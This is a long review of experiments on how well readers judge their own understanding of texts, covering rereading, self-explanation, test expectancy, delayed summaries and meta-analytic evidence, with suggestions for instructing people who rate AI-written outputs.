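People who explain a text spend more time on it, so a fair test has to compare them with people who read it twice. Reading twice can also make ratings more accurate. Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000) found this in two experiments reported in *The rereading effect*, with a median gamma of 0.60 between ratings and test scores. This is as high as the figures for delayed summaries, but those are means. Gammas calculated from only a few texts are often exactly +1, which can pull the median well above the mean. Some later experiments, including ones by Chiang and colleagues (2010) and Margolin and Snyder (2018), did not find the effect.

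Griffin, Wiley and Thiede suggested that rereading helps only some readers judge their own understanding. Understanding a text and keeping track of how well one understands it are separate tasks that compete for attention. Someone who is struggling with the sentences has little attention left for noticing that the argument doesn't hold together. The sentences are easier on a second reading, so that reader can then keep track of their understanding too. A strong reader could do both the first time, and so should gain much less from rereading.

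The researchers randomly assigned 75 psychology students to read each text once or twice. The results came from four texts, on evolution, volcanoes, ice ages and racial differences in IQ scores. After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and then judged whether 16 to 20 statements were true or false. The statements required inference, so students could not answer from memory of the wording. The researchers used Pearson correlations instead of gamma, though they got similar results with both.

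The mean correlation between ratings and scores was 0.22 for students who read once and 0.46 for students who read twice. Nearly all of the gain came from the weaker readers. Reading ability explained a quarter of the variation in accuracy among students who read once and none of it among students who read twice.

The researchers measured reading ability by the students' overall scores on the same four tests. This isn't circular, because relative accuracy depends only on which texts a student did better or worse on, not on the student's overall level. In a pilot group of 50, these ability scores correlated at 0.64 with scores on a standard reading test.

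### Explaining on the second reading

The second experiment, with 94 students, added a group that read each text twice and silently explained it on the second reading. Their instructions included suggested questions to ask, such as what a paragraph added and how it related to earlier ones, and a 50-word sample text with comments on each sentence. They got no practice or feedback.

| | Mean correlation between ratings and scores | Mean rating, from 1 to 7 |
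|---|---|---|
| Read once | 0.21 | 4.60 |
| Read twice | 0.39 | 4.45 |
| Read twice and explained | 0.63 | 4.62 |

Explaining the text improved the accuracy of students' judgments reliably more than rereading did. This time, rereading had no statistically significant overall advantage over reading once, but it did help weaker readers, as before. It also helped students with low working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. The researchers measured this by having students remember letters or words while checking sentences or sums. Explaining helped students regardless of their reading ability or working memory.

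The explainers judged better which texts they had understood, but they did not score reliably higher on the tests than the other groups. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede concluded that a reader only has to attempt an explanation, because even a failed attempt is informative. Explaining also took little extra time, with explainers spending about 366 seconds on each text and rereaders about 320.

Perhaps explaining made students pay more attention to whether they understood, without giving them better cues. The researchers doubted this because rereading also frees attention but didn't help the strong readers, whereas explaining did. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't ask the students what they had based their ratings on. Each group had only about 30 students, and each student's correlation came from four texts, so 0.63 is a rough estimate.

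The result held up in a larger experiment in 2019, when Griffin and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to 160 students, with 40 in each group. Students who explained the texts to themselves predicted their scores on tests of inferences about how ideas connect better than students who just read, by three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.75). Explaining also added to the benefit of knowing what kind of test to expect. As with delayed diagrams, the improvement did not extend to students' predictions of their scores on tests of memory for details in the same texts.

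### When explaining does not help

Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley got a less encouraging result in 2014. Students read six texts with decorative photographs, simple diagrams of the process described, or no illustrations. In the first experiment, students who saw the photographs judged their understanding less accurately than those who saw plain text, while the diagrams made no difference. In the second, Jaeger and Wiley told some students to explain each text silently to themselves.

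Explaining did not improve accuracy overall. It also did not change how often students relied on situation-model cues, although the theory predicts an increase. These results are one reason to doubt the method. Another is the 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, in which the pooled effect of self-explanation was not statistically significant. However, *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) reports that explaining did help in the second experiment when the texts came with diagrams. Both descriptions can be right if explaining helped the students who had diagrams but made little difference on average. A diagram gives readers something to check their explanation against, much as the correct diagrams did for Braumann and colleagues' students.

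One proposed reason for the failure is that explaining overloads readers. Understanding a text and judging one's understanding may already compete for attention, and explaining adds a third task. Readers who are short of attention may then judge their understanding by easy cues, such as how interesting the topic is. Students in the 2008 experiment may have avoided this problem because they explained only on the second reading, when the text was already familiar.

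Other results make overload unlikely as a general explanation. If explaining a text overloaded readers, those with low working memory should have gained least from it in the 2008 study, but they gained as much as everyone else. Explaining also helped in the 2019 study, where students were told to explain "as you read each text", with no mention of a second reading. Overload might still matter when a text is very hard or when the reader also has to make sense of pictures. An experiment could test this by having people explain the same texts on either a first or a second reading. Until then, it seems safer to have raters read an output once before explaining it.

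Another possibility is that some students told to explain never did. Because the explanations were silent, the main evidence that the 2008 students had followed the instructions was the extra time they took. In Brasfield's second experiment, 39 students had to explain texts in writing while restudying them, and 40 only had to reread. Afterward, 28 percent of the explainers said they had used self-explanation as a strategy, compared with 43 percent of the rereaders. Every explainer had typed something, but the length and quality of the answers varied. Some students may have been unsure what "self-explanation" meant, but the figures also suggest that people will type an answer without explaining much. Brasfield recommended giving students examples and steps to follow, as the earlier experiments had.

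Jaeger and Wiley's photographs also show how a text's appearance can distort judgments of it. Wiley and her coauthors describe a 2010 experiment by Serra and Dunlosky in which students predicted higher scores for a text on lightning when it came with photographs of lightning, although the photographs did not help them learn. In their own experiments, analogies could make judgments less accurate among students who did not use situation-model cues. Wiley, Griffin and colleagues extend the warning to graphs and animations in *Analogies and Graphics can lead to Illusions of Understanding*. AI systems can easily add all of these to an output, so a rater may think a well-illustrated report is clearer than it is. Trying to explain the report could help, but only if the rater then judges it by how the explanation went and not by how good the report looks.

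### Explaining in a university course

Most of these experiments used texts that students had no reason to care about. In *Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues (2016) studied students in a real course on research methods. Students in one condition explained the readings to themselves and also learned to expect questions that required inference. Their ratings had better relative accuracy than those of a comparison group, and they used better study strategies and scored higher on quizzes. The groups also differed in absolute accuracy. Because the students got both kinds of instruction together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from explaining.

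*Exploring the Mediators and Moderators of Metacomprehension Accuracy* (2016), a later project, provides better evidence on that point. The US Institute of Education Sciences funded Wiley and Griffin for four years to study about 1,000 first-year students in introductory psychology. At the start of the course, the students judged their understanding even less accurately than people usually do in laboratory experiments. The researchers attribute this to the readings all being on related topics. Glenberg and Epstein had seen the same thing when they looked at accuracy within a single field. Related readings may also be closer to what raters face, since someone who scores fifty answers to similar questions has to tell apart texts that are much alike.

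In the first phase of the project, some students wrote explanations while studying, others came up with examples, and others only reread. All of them then retook practice tests. Accuracy improved significantly more among the students who wrote explanations than in the other groups. Students who started college less prepared also benefited, which is further evidence that explaining doesn't overload weaker readers. In a separate study, students who made predictions to connect theories with evidence gained only a little.

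The benefits did not last long, however. In a study by Wiley, Guerrero and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the Boundaries*, 346 students read six textbook excerpts of about 800 words each, on topics such as sampling bias and cognitive dissonance. While reading, one group wrote a summary of each excerpt, and the other explained in writing its main idea and how its studies or examples supported that idea. Students then chose three of the six topics to restudy for five minutes, either in the same session or a week later, and took a test on all six.

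Students who had explained the text did better on the test than students who had summarized it, but only if they restudied in the same session. When they restudied a week later, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers think that what students notice while explaining helps them choose what to restudy only while it is fresh in memory. This is a guess, because they did not report how accurate the students' judgments were. If it is right, a rater should decide whether to accept an output soon after explaining it, rather than after explaining a whole batch.

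This experiment doesn't settle whether explaining works better than summarizing, because the students wrote their summaries while reading, and immediate summaries had not improved judgments in earlier experiments either. The explanation group also got more guidance, including a list of questions to ask and an example. A fairer experiment would compare explanations with delayed summaries, using the same texts and tests. In separate experiments, the mean correlation for explaining was 0.63, close to the gammas of 0.55 to 0.63 that college students usually reached with delayed summaries, but delayed summaries have produced that result more often.

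### Drawing a map, or explaining afterward

Readers can also build a situation model on paper by drawing a concept map, in which labeled lines connect a text's main concepts. Unlike readers who explain a text silently, they can look back at the map instead of keeping earlier connections in mind. Redford, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin found in 2012 that seventh graders who drew concept maps judged their understanding more accurately than a control group, while those who received finished maps did not. Writing keywords also helped readers judge their understanding, but reading someone else's keywords did not. An AI-written summary or map attached to an output would therefore probably not be a substitute for one the rater makes.

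Fukaya (2013) tested whether people need to produce an explanation or only expect to give one. People who expect to explain a text later might read more carefully and look for connections, which could give them better cues for judging their understanding. In two experiments, college students read five texts and rated their understanding of each. One group explained the texts after reading them, another expected to but never had to, and a control group had no such expectation. The students who gave explanations judged their understanding more accurately than both other groups.

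These students explained the texts after reading, so they also had to recall them, as people do when they write a delayed summary. Fukaya's results therefore don't show whether the explaining or the recalling helped. But they do suggest that warning raters they might have to justify a decision would not improve their judgments of their own understanding, and that raters would need to write the justification before giving a score.

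### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known evidence that explaining changes how people see their own understanding comes from 2002 research by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They asked people to rate their understanding of how devices such as zippers and flush toilets work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for explanations of how things work than for knowledge of facts, procedures or stories.

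Other researchers have replicated the drop in ratings, so it is fairly well established that people become less confident that they understand something when they have to explain how it works. Mills and Keil found the drop among elementary school children in 2004, and Fernbach and colleagues found it in 2013 when they asked adults to explain how government policies work. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the policy experiments in 2021, in preregistered studies with several hundred people each, and participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them.

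Lower overall confidence, though, does not show that people got better at telling which devices they understood best. In Griffin, Wiley and Thiede's experiment, explaining made students much better at judging which texts they understood best, but their average rating was almost the same as in the group that read once.

The difference may arise because students who explained an article could look at it while they did so, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to explain from what they already knew. Thiede and colleagues' students also gave lower ratings when they had to write summaries from memory, even when they wrote them immediately and became no better at sorting the texts. If this is the reason, raters who explain an output with the text still on the screen may get better at picking out the outputs they have misunderstood, but may not become more cautious overall. Putting the output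 away first might make them more cautious, at the risk of rejecting some outputs they had understood well enough.

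## Do practice tests and knowing what will be asked help more?

A practice test can help readers judge their own understanding by showing them whether they can answer questions about a text and what kind of understanding the real test will require. Researchers can also tell readers what to expect on the test, which takes much less work than having them summarize or explain every text. In one experiment, telling students what to expect improved their judgments about as much as self-explanation did, but a later study with similar texts found no benefit.

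### Finding out whether you can answer

People who can see the answer while they study often assume they will still know it later. Soderstrom and Bjork (2014) call this illusion of competence the foresight bias, and report in *Testing facilitates the regulation of subsequent study time* that testing reduces it. People who try to answer a question and fail are less likely to think they know the answer.

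Practice questions have similar benefits for texts. Pressley and colleagues (1987) and Ghatala and colleagues (1989) found that practice questions improved absolute accuracy. Maki and Serra (1992) found that relative accuracy improved when readers took practice tests on the same texts as the final test. But Griffin and colleagues point out that these readers could predict their next score from how they did on the practice test, without considering how well the text made sense to them. That works only if the two tests are alike, and Glenberg and colleagues found in the 1980s that practice questions helped only when they drew on knowledge closely related to what the final test required.

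A test score can still be a better guide than the reader's own impression. Brasfield describes a 2017 experiment by Thiede and colleagues in which participants read three texts, rated their understanding and took a test. Some then had to restudy the text they had rated lowest, some had to restudy the text with their lowest test score, and others restudied the one they had chosen. Those who followed their test scores learned the most. For raters, though, someone would have to write and mark questions about every output, which could take longer than rating it.

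### Writing your own questions

Readers could write the questions themselves. Bugg and McDaniel (2012) tried this with 48 undergraduates in *Selective Benefits of Question Self-Generation and Answering for Remembering Expository Text*. The students read four short passages, on topics such as spiders and Antarctica, and then studied each one again in one of three ways. One group reread it. The second wrote and answered three questions about details, such as the size of Antarctica's ice cap. The third wrote and answered three conceptual questions, such as why nobody can map Antarctica's crevasses (snow hides them, and they keep moving). The conceptual questions required information from more than one sentence.

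After studying all four passages, the students predicted how well they would remember the details and the concepts in each, then took a test on both. The table shows the results for the conceptual questions. Predictions and scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the correlation between each student's predictions and scores across the four passages, averaged over students.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Overconfidence | Mean correlation |
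|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Wrote detail questions | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Wrote conceptual questions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 | −0.16 |

Writing conceptual questions almost eliminated overconfidence, but mainly because the students' scores rose to the level they had predicted. Bugg and McDaniel caution that this probably does not reflect better self-monitoring. On the detail questions, where their scores had not improved, the same students overestimated their performance by 0.29. They also could not tell which passages they had learned best, since none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. These correlations are rough estimates, based on 16 students per group and only four passages, but they show no sign of improvement.

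One possible reason is that the students could look at the passage while they wrote and answered their questions. They answered at least 99 percent of them correctly, so they had almost no mistakes to learn from. Their questions also often didn't cover what the test asked. Students whose conceptual questions overlapped most with the test scored 0.77 on its conceptual questions, while the rest scored 0.58, not far above the students who only reread. Raters who write their own questions may have the same problem if they don't think to ask about the part of an output that is wrong.

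### Telling readers what to expect

Sample questions about other texts can show readers what kind of test to expect without revealing how well they understand the texts they will judge. In 2011, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin told some graduate students in education to expect questions about specific information and others to expect questions about connections between parts of a text. Each group practiced on sample questions of the kind it expected. Everyone then read new texts, rated their understanding and took both kinds of test. Each group's ratings predicted its scores more accurately on the test it expected.

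Every group in the study was led to expect a particular kind of question, so the results could not show whether expecting inference questions improved judgments or expecting memory questions made them worse. The participants were also graduate students in education, who had already learned about different kinds of comprehension questions and might have been unusually good at using information about the test. Griffin and colleagues addressed both problems in 2019, in the first of four experiments. The design follows a plan in *Improving Metacomprehension and Self-Regulated Learning From Scientific Texts* (2007), an Institute of Education Sciences grant that helped pay for the research, so the researchers probably did not choose the design to fit their results.

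They randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to three groups:

- The memory group heard that the tests would cover specific details, and practiced on detail questions about three sample texts.
- The comprehension group heard that the tests would cover "their ability to make connections across different parts of the text," and practiced on inference questions about the same samples.
- The control group heard only that there would be a test, and read the samples without seeing any questions.

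The students then read six texts of 650 to 900 words, on topics such as antibiotics, volcanoes and monetary policy. For each text, they predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly, and later took one test on details and one on inferences. One inference question asked where a volcano is least likely to occur. The answer was the middle of a continent because, according to the text, most volcanoes occur at the edges of continents, along island chains or under the sea.

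The control group's predictions matched its detail scores better than its inference scores, by 0.39 standard deviations. In the memory group, this gap was 0.89. The comprehension group's predictions instead matched its inference scores better, by 0.69 standard deviations. So students seem to judge their understanding of a text by how well they remember it, unless someone tells them otherwise. The comprehension group's predictions became more accurate for the inference tests but less accurate for the detail tests.

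### Does the description matter, or the examples?

In the second experiment, 80 students got only the description of the test or only the sample questions. The description alone was enough. Students who were told that the test would be about connections predicted their inference scores 0.70 standard deviations better than their detail scores.

Sample questions alone did not work. Students who had practiced on inference questions still made predictions that matched their detail scores better than their inference scores. Griffin and colleagues suggest that these students mistook the samples for difficult memory questions, because they were used to those from multiple-choice tests at school. But when the researchers gave another group of readers definitions of memory and inference questions, the readers classified the questions correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

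Students told to expect a comprehension test also predicted scores 0.85 standard deviations lower than students told to expect a memory test. Somewhat lower predictions were reasonable because the inference questions were harder. But Griffin and colleagues studied only relative accuracy, so it is unclear whether the lower predictions were closer to the actual scores.

### Do readers read differently or judge differently?

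Students who expect inference questions might read more carefully and look for connections, much as they do when explaining a text to themselves. Or they might read as usual but base their predictions on different cues. To find out, Griffin and colleagues had 72 students read all six texts before learning what type of test they would take. The students then got a description of the test and sample questions, and made their predictions.

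The instruction still worked when students received it after reading, so it must have changed how they judged their understanding. Students in the comprehension group predicted their inference scores better than their detail scores, by 0.57 standard deviations, while the other two groups tended to predict their detail scores better. The effect was somewhat smaller than in the first experiment, so knowing what to expect before reading may also help readers notice useful cues as they read.

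In the fourth experiment, self-explanation alone raised relative accuracy on the inference tests by 0.75 standard deviations, and the instruction alone raised it by 0.79. Students who had both were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than students who had only one. The instruction therefore probably did more than get students to explain the texts to themselves, since otherwise it should have added little for students who were already doing so.

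### Why can one sentence make such a difference?

A reader asked how well they understood a passage on digestion could check whether they remember the names of the organs, or whether they could explain what would happen if one organ failed. Both are reasonable ways to interpret the question, but only the second would help them predict their score on an inference test. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2008) put this idea in the title of a conference paper, *To Understand Your Understanding, You Must Understand What Understanding Means*.

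This could explain why readers can improve without writing anything. Many may already have useful cues, such as confusion about a conclusion, but ignore those cues because they think they are supposed to remember the text. Thinking about a text after a delay did not improve readers' judgments in the 2005 keyword experiments, but those readers may not have known what to think about.

Experience at school may shape what readers think comprehension means. In *Elementary School Experience with Comprehension Testing May Influence Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Redford and colleagues (2012) studied seventh and eighth graders. Students whose early schooling had emphasized deep understanding and inference judged their own understanding more accurately than those with more typical schooling, and made better choices about what to restudy. This was not an experiment, so other differences between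 the students could explain the result.

Griffin and colleagues also argue that readers can apply the instruction to new texts on their own, whereas a delayed summary probably helps them judge only the text they summarized. Students in their experiments applied it to texts on topics the samples had not covered. But the researchers did not test whether students would still do so weeks later, or without a test to prepare for.

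### A study that found no benefit

In a University of Alabama dissertation on restudying, Brasfield could not reproduce the effect, despite adapting the texts and inference tests from Griffin and colleagues' materials. Sixty-five students expected a comprehension test and 66 expected a memory test. Relative accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (b = 0.06, p = 0.199) and was almost as low as it usually is without any help. The groups also chose what to restudy in much the same way.

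These groups were larger than any in Griffin and colleagues' experiments, so the result deserves some weight. One possible explanation is that Brasfield's students got definitions of memory and comprehension but no sample questions. A description alone had worked in Griffin and colleagues' second experiment, but that experiment had only 20 students in each group, so its result may have been partly luck. If so, readers may need both a description and examples, which students had in the other three experiments. Or Brasfield's students may have paid little attention to a definition on a screen. Brasfield measured how motivated students were to do well on the final test, but not how motivated they were when they made their predictions.

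### What to tell raters

A rater scoring an AI-written report from 1 to 7 faces the same ambiguity as a student rating a passage on digestion. Without further guidance, the rater may give a high score because the report was easy to follow and its main points are easy to remember. The instructions could tell the rater that a reviewer will check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and whether the rater can say what would change if a key assumption were false. They should include an example of a report that fails such a check and explain why it fails, since sample questions without an explanation did not help students.

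This instruction would take far less time than requiring a summary of every output. Raters could learn it once and see a short reminder beside the score box, because students benefited even when they were told what to expect after reading. But Brasfield's result makes it risky to rely on the instruction alone. Raters could also ignore it without anyone noticing, whereas a summary leaves a record to inspect. For important outputs, it may be better to combine the instruction with a writing task. Wiley and colleagues found that a similar combination, in which students explained the text to themselves and expected a comprehension test, worked in a real university course.

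The choice of faults to mention also matters. Students who expected inference questions became worse at predicting their scores on details, so raters who look for gaps in the reasoning may be less aware of which figures they haven't taken in. That may be acceptable if the output stays on the screen, because raters can look up a forgotten figure, though they won't find a sentence that points out a missing step in the argument. When researchers let students look at the texts during the tests, the students' scores rose substantially on detail questions but not on inference questions.

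## How large and how reliable are the improvements?

On average, the methods described so far make readers noticeably better at telling which texts they have understood, though the improvement varies a lot between experiments. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, estimated the average improvement by pooling 28 effects from 17 papers, with 2,236 school and university students. They included only experiments with expository texts, test questions that required inference or application, and a comparison group that got no help. They also left out methods tested in only one suitable study, such as writing one's own questions.

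The mean correlation between readers' ratings and their test scores was 0.14 without help and 0.41 with one of the methods. If these correlations are read as gammas, readers put about 57 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order without help and about 70 with it. The baseline of 0.14 is lower than the 0.24 that the same researchers reported in a broader meta-analysis that year. The difference may be due to the broader analysis not requiring inference questions, since readers without help tend to judge how much they remember.

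Prinz and colleagues found an improvement of Hedges's g = 0.46 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60), a medium effect by the usual convention. This measure is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation among readers, with a correction for small samples. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader who used one of the methods would be more accurate than a randomly chosen reader who didn't about 63 times out of 100.

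### Which method works best?

| Method | Number of effects | Improvement in relative accuracy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test expectancy | 3 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 1.27 |
| Delayed diagrams | 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.21 |
| Delayed summaries | 6 | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
| Concept mapping | 2 | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 |
| Delayed keywords | 7 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
| Self-explanation | 2 | 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.89 |
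| Rereading | 6 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

The evidence for this ranking is weak. Seven methods make 21 possible comparisons, and about one would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. Only two were significant, with test expectancy doing better than delayed keywords and rereading, and neither difference remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The choice of method explained only about 3 percent of the real variation between effects.

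The estimate for test expectancy comes from only three experiments, all in one paper by Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, in which 104 students received the test-expectancy instruction. Including Brasfield's later null result would probably lower the average. The estimate for self-explanation averages two results, one clearly positive (0.89) and one negative (−0.32), and leaves out the successful 2008 experiment.

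### Why do the results vary so much?

The results of small experiments always vary somewhat by chance, but Prinz and colleagues estimated that 65 percent of the variation reflected real differences between experiments (I² = 65%). A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. A company that adopted one of these methods could therefore expect some benefit but might get none.

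The results are much more consistent for college students who write delayed summaries, with all five estimates between 0.57 and 0.72. The sixth estimate, −0.18, comes from children. Across all the delayed generation tasks, the average effect was 0.62 for university students (0.39 to 0.86) and 0.31 for school students (0.10 to 0.52), a difference just short of statistical significance. Since raters are adults, the university figure is probably the better guide for them.

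### Missing studies and independent replications

Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked, so a meta-analysis can overstate an effect. Prinz and colleagues checked for this by plotting each effect against its precision. Small experiments should scatter evenly around the average, but there was a gap where small experiments with weak results should have been. They then used trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in. Adding four studies lowered g from 0.46 to 0.41. They also calculated that it would take 843 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall result nonsignificant.

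The last figure is only partly reassuring. Unpublished experiments may have found negative effects, in which case far fewer would be enough to make the average effect nonsignificant. The average could also shrink considerably and remain significant. Trim and fill is less reliable when the true effects differ between experiments, as they do here. Publication bias may therefore have inflated the average by more than 0.05, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

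A greater concern is that a small group of researchers produced most of the evidence. Thiede, Wiley, Griffin or Dunlosky coauthored the papers behind 22 of the 28 effects, and 20 of those 22 were 0.40 or higher. The six effects from other researchers were 0.69, 0.47, −0.01, −0.11, −0.13 and −0.18.

This contrast is probably less serious than it looks, because there were other reasons to expect little improvement from the methods or readers behind the four results near or below zero. Two of those results come from rereading and two from a single experiment with children. The two positive results come from van de Pol and colleagues' delayed diagrams and from a keyword experiment by Waldeyer and Roelle. In the keyword experiment, the mean correlation was 0.43 for students who wrote delayed keywords and 0.11 for those who did not. This is the only test in the meta-analysis in which researchers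 outside the circle gave university students a delayed generation task, and one experiment with 65 usable participants is not much independent confirmation.

### Younger readers and similar texts

Children benefit less consistently than adults. In their second 2011 keyword experiment, de Bruin, Thiede and colleagues found that delayed keywords raised sixth graders' mean gamma from 0.00 to 0.42. Fourth graders who wrote keywords had a mean gamma of 0.11, compared with 0.18 for those who didn't.

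The result for sixth graders failed to replicate. In *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, Engelen, Camp, van de Pol and de Bruin (2018) gave the same texts and tests to 282 sixth graders in the Netherlands. In each of two sessions, the children read three texts of about 300 words, wrote keywords, a summary or nothing, and then predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each text. For the 255 children with complete data, the mean gamma was 0.17 with no writing, 0.09 with keywords and 0.05 with summaries. These differences could easily have arisen by chance.

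The materials may have made an improvement hard to detect. Most of the correct answers paraphrased something the text stated outright, so the tests only partly measured the situation model. The five questions on each text also had low internal consistency, with reliabilities between 0.24 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect, and unreliable scores are hard to predict. The delay was also short, since the children read only a few hundred words of other material between a text and its summary. But Engelen and colleagues had copied the materials and the keyword procedure from the earlier experiment, so these problems cannot easily explain why the method worked the first time and not the second.

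Other results with children are just as mixed. In a 2014 dissertation on middle-school students, Pao found no benefit from keywords. But in 2017, Thiede and colleagues found that keywords raised the mean correlation from 0.04 to 0.41 among 349 school students, the largest sample in the meta-analysis. Prinz and colleagues suggest that younger readers may lack the mental capacity to write good summaries or keywords and may need extensive training first. An adult rating an output in an unfamiliar field might have similar trouble.

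Almost all the positive evidence comes from experiments with separate texts on different topics, such as volcanoes and monetary policy. Guerrero, Griffin and Wiley reported in 2022 that readers' baseline accuracy is lower when the texts resemble each other. Two graduate theses had null results, and in one of them the readers judged parts of a single text instead of whole texts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a summary would help a rater find the section of a long report that they failed to follow.

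### Do the tasks improve understanding?

Delayed summaries, keywords and diagrams do not seem to improve readers' understanding directly. Across 15 effects, Prinz and colleagues found almost no difference in test scores between students who did one of these tasks and those who did not (g = −0.03, confidence interval −0.17 to 0.11).

Delayed summaries had the lowest average (−0.17), and in two experiments students who wrote them scored reliably lower. Thiede and colleagues' psychology students answered 5.84 of ten questions correctly after writing delayed summaries and 6.31 after writing nothing. The Dutch sixth graders answered 2.82 of five correctly after writing summaries and 3.16 after writing nothing. Perhaps the extra work tired them before the test.

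Methods that affect how people read looked more promising, although each estimate rests on only two or three experiments. The effect on test scores was 0.67 for concept mapping (confidence interval 0.22 to 1.13). It was 0.37 for self-explanation and 0.36 for test expectancy, but both confidence intervals included zero.

Recalling a text silently does not seem to help either. In one experiment, 210 people studied five passages. Some judged their learning after a delay without seeing the passage, and some were also told to recall it in their heads. Neither task improved comprehension a week later. The researchers suspected that people had relied on a quick sense of familiarity or had recalled too little to benefit.

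Readers may still benefit when they can choose what to reread. They did in Thiede and colleagues' 2003 keyword experiment, but a later experiment with 213 psychology undergraduates did not reproduce the benefit. The students read six texts for two and a half minutes each and wrote up to six keywords for each text, either right after reading it or after reading all six texts. They then wrote down what they could recall, restudied any texts they chose for up to ten minutes, and tried to recall the texts again.

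On average, the students recalled 4.6 ideas per text the first time and 7.0 the second, but the delayed-keyword group did not improve more than the immediate group. The procedure had encouraged everyone to restudy, which may have hidden a difference between the groups. The test also measured free recall, while half of the questions in the 2003 experiment required inference. Even so, this experiment was much larger than the original, and its result makes the gain from rereading less certain.

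### Do they reduce overconfidence?

Prinz and colleagues did not pool results on absolute accuracy, because few researchers had measured it. The individual results are mixed, with an improvement for diagrams but not for keywords.

In an experiment with 213 undergraduates, delaying the task seems at first to have helped. The students rated their learning of each text from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much the students recalled. Students who wrote keywords immediately overestimated their learning by 2.08 points, and those who wrote them after a delay overestimated it by 1.79.

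The measure was crude, however. Each text contained 60 ideas, and the researchers treated a rating of 6 as a prediction of recalling at least 50 of them. Since the students recalled fewer than five on average, most fell into the lowest of the six recall bands whatever rating they had given. The measure therefore depended mainly on how high the ratings were, and the result shows only that students gave slightly lower ratings after delayed keywords than after immediate ones. The study had no group without keywords.

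In the same experiment, students who listed more keywords overestimated their learning more. This is some evidence that people become more confident when they write more, as Koriat's accessibility hypothesis would predict. But the immediate group also listed more keywords than the delayed group (3.96 versus 2.46 per text), so the timing of the task may explain part of this relationship.

Among the Dutch sixth graders, writing did not bring predictions closer to scores. Children who wrote nothing were almost exactly right on average, predicting 3.17 correct answers per text and getting 3.16. Those who wrote keywords were underconfident, predicting 2.76 and getting 3.02. Those who wrote summaries were overconfident, predicting 3.02 and getting 2.82. Compared with the children who wrote nothing, the summary writers predicted 0.15 fewer correct answers per text but got 0.34 fewer.

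Students can also remain substantially overconfident after explaining what they have learned. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* describes an experiment in which students either recalled what they had studied or explained it in writing, in a chat or aloud. Afterward, all four groups overestimated their understanding by between 0.50 and 0.85 standard deviations, and the groups did not differ reliably. The experiment had no comparison group that did none of these activities, so it is unclear whether they reduced overconfidence.

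### What poor summaries reveal

Writing a summary helps readers judge their own understanding only if the summary's quality, or the difficulty of writing it, reflects how well they understood the text. College students' summaries reflect their understanding reasonably well. Thiede and Anderson found that test scores were higher when a summary contained more ideas and when its meaning was closer to that of a model summary.

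Children often write much less informative summaries than college students do. Earlier research cited by Engelen and colleagues found that children recall fewer ideas, are less sensitive to which ideas matter, and use more words to express each one. Summaries by a sample of ten of the Dutch sixth graders averaged 30 words, about a tenth the length of the texts.

The researchers had planned to check what these summaries contained. Two people classified each idea as a main idea, a detail, a mistake or something not in the text. They agreed on only 68 percent of the ideas. The researchers revised the instructions, but agreement was then 66 percent, and they dropped the analysis.

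The keywords were easier to sort, and about half of them were main ideas. But the number of main ideas a child listed for a text did not reliably predict the child's score on it. The children gave higher ratings to texts for which they had listed more main ideas or more details. They seem to have relied on the keywords even though the keywords were a poor guide to their scores, which may be why the task failed.

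Teachers could not learn much from the children's writing either. Fourteen of them saw what their own students had written and predicted each student's score on each text. They did no better than chance at telling which texts a student had understood (mean gamma −0.02 across all conditions), and they tended to predict higher scores when a student's keywords contained mistakes.

The teachers' knowledge of their students may have misled them, so Engelen and colleagues asked 15 other teachers to judge anonymous work from 20 of the children. The mean gamma was 0.23 when these teachers read keywords and −0.10 when they read summaries, even though most of them said they had looked for main ideas. Companies that plan to have supervisors check raters' summaries could have the same problem. A supervisor would probably learn more from an adult's summary than the teachers did from a child's, but might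 still be unable to tell whether the rater had understood the output.

Other tasks may show more clearly what a person has understood. Schleinschok, Eitel and Scheiter (2017) had learners draw a picture after reading each passage. According to Prinz and colleagues, the quality of the drawings strongly predicted how well learners had understood the passages, and learners took that quality into account when they judged their own understanding. They also rated their understanding lower for passages that took more effort, although effort was a poor predictor of their actual understanding.

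### Problems instead of prose

Many AI outputs are code, calculations or proofs, and research on problem solving may be a better guide than research on texts to how well people judge their understanding of these. A 2024 meta-analysis of 35 studies found that interventions made students somewhat better at judging their own performance at problem solving, with an average effect of g = 0.25. This is about half the average effect for texts, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the interventions differed. Some researchers had students generate explanations or answer questions about their own thinking, while others gave them feedback on how accurate their judgments had been. Some individual studies found that such help worked, and others did not.

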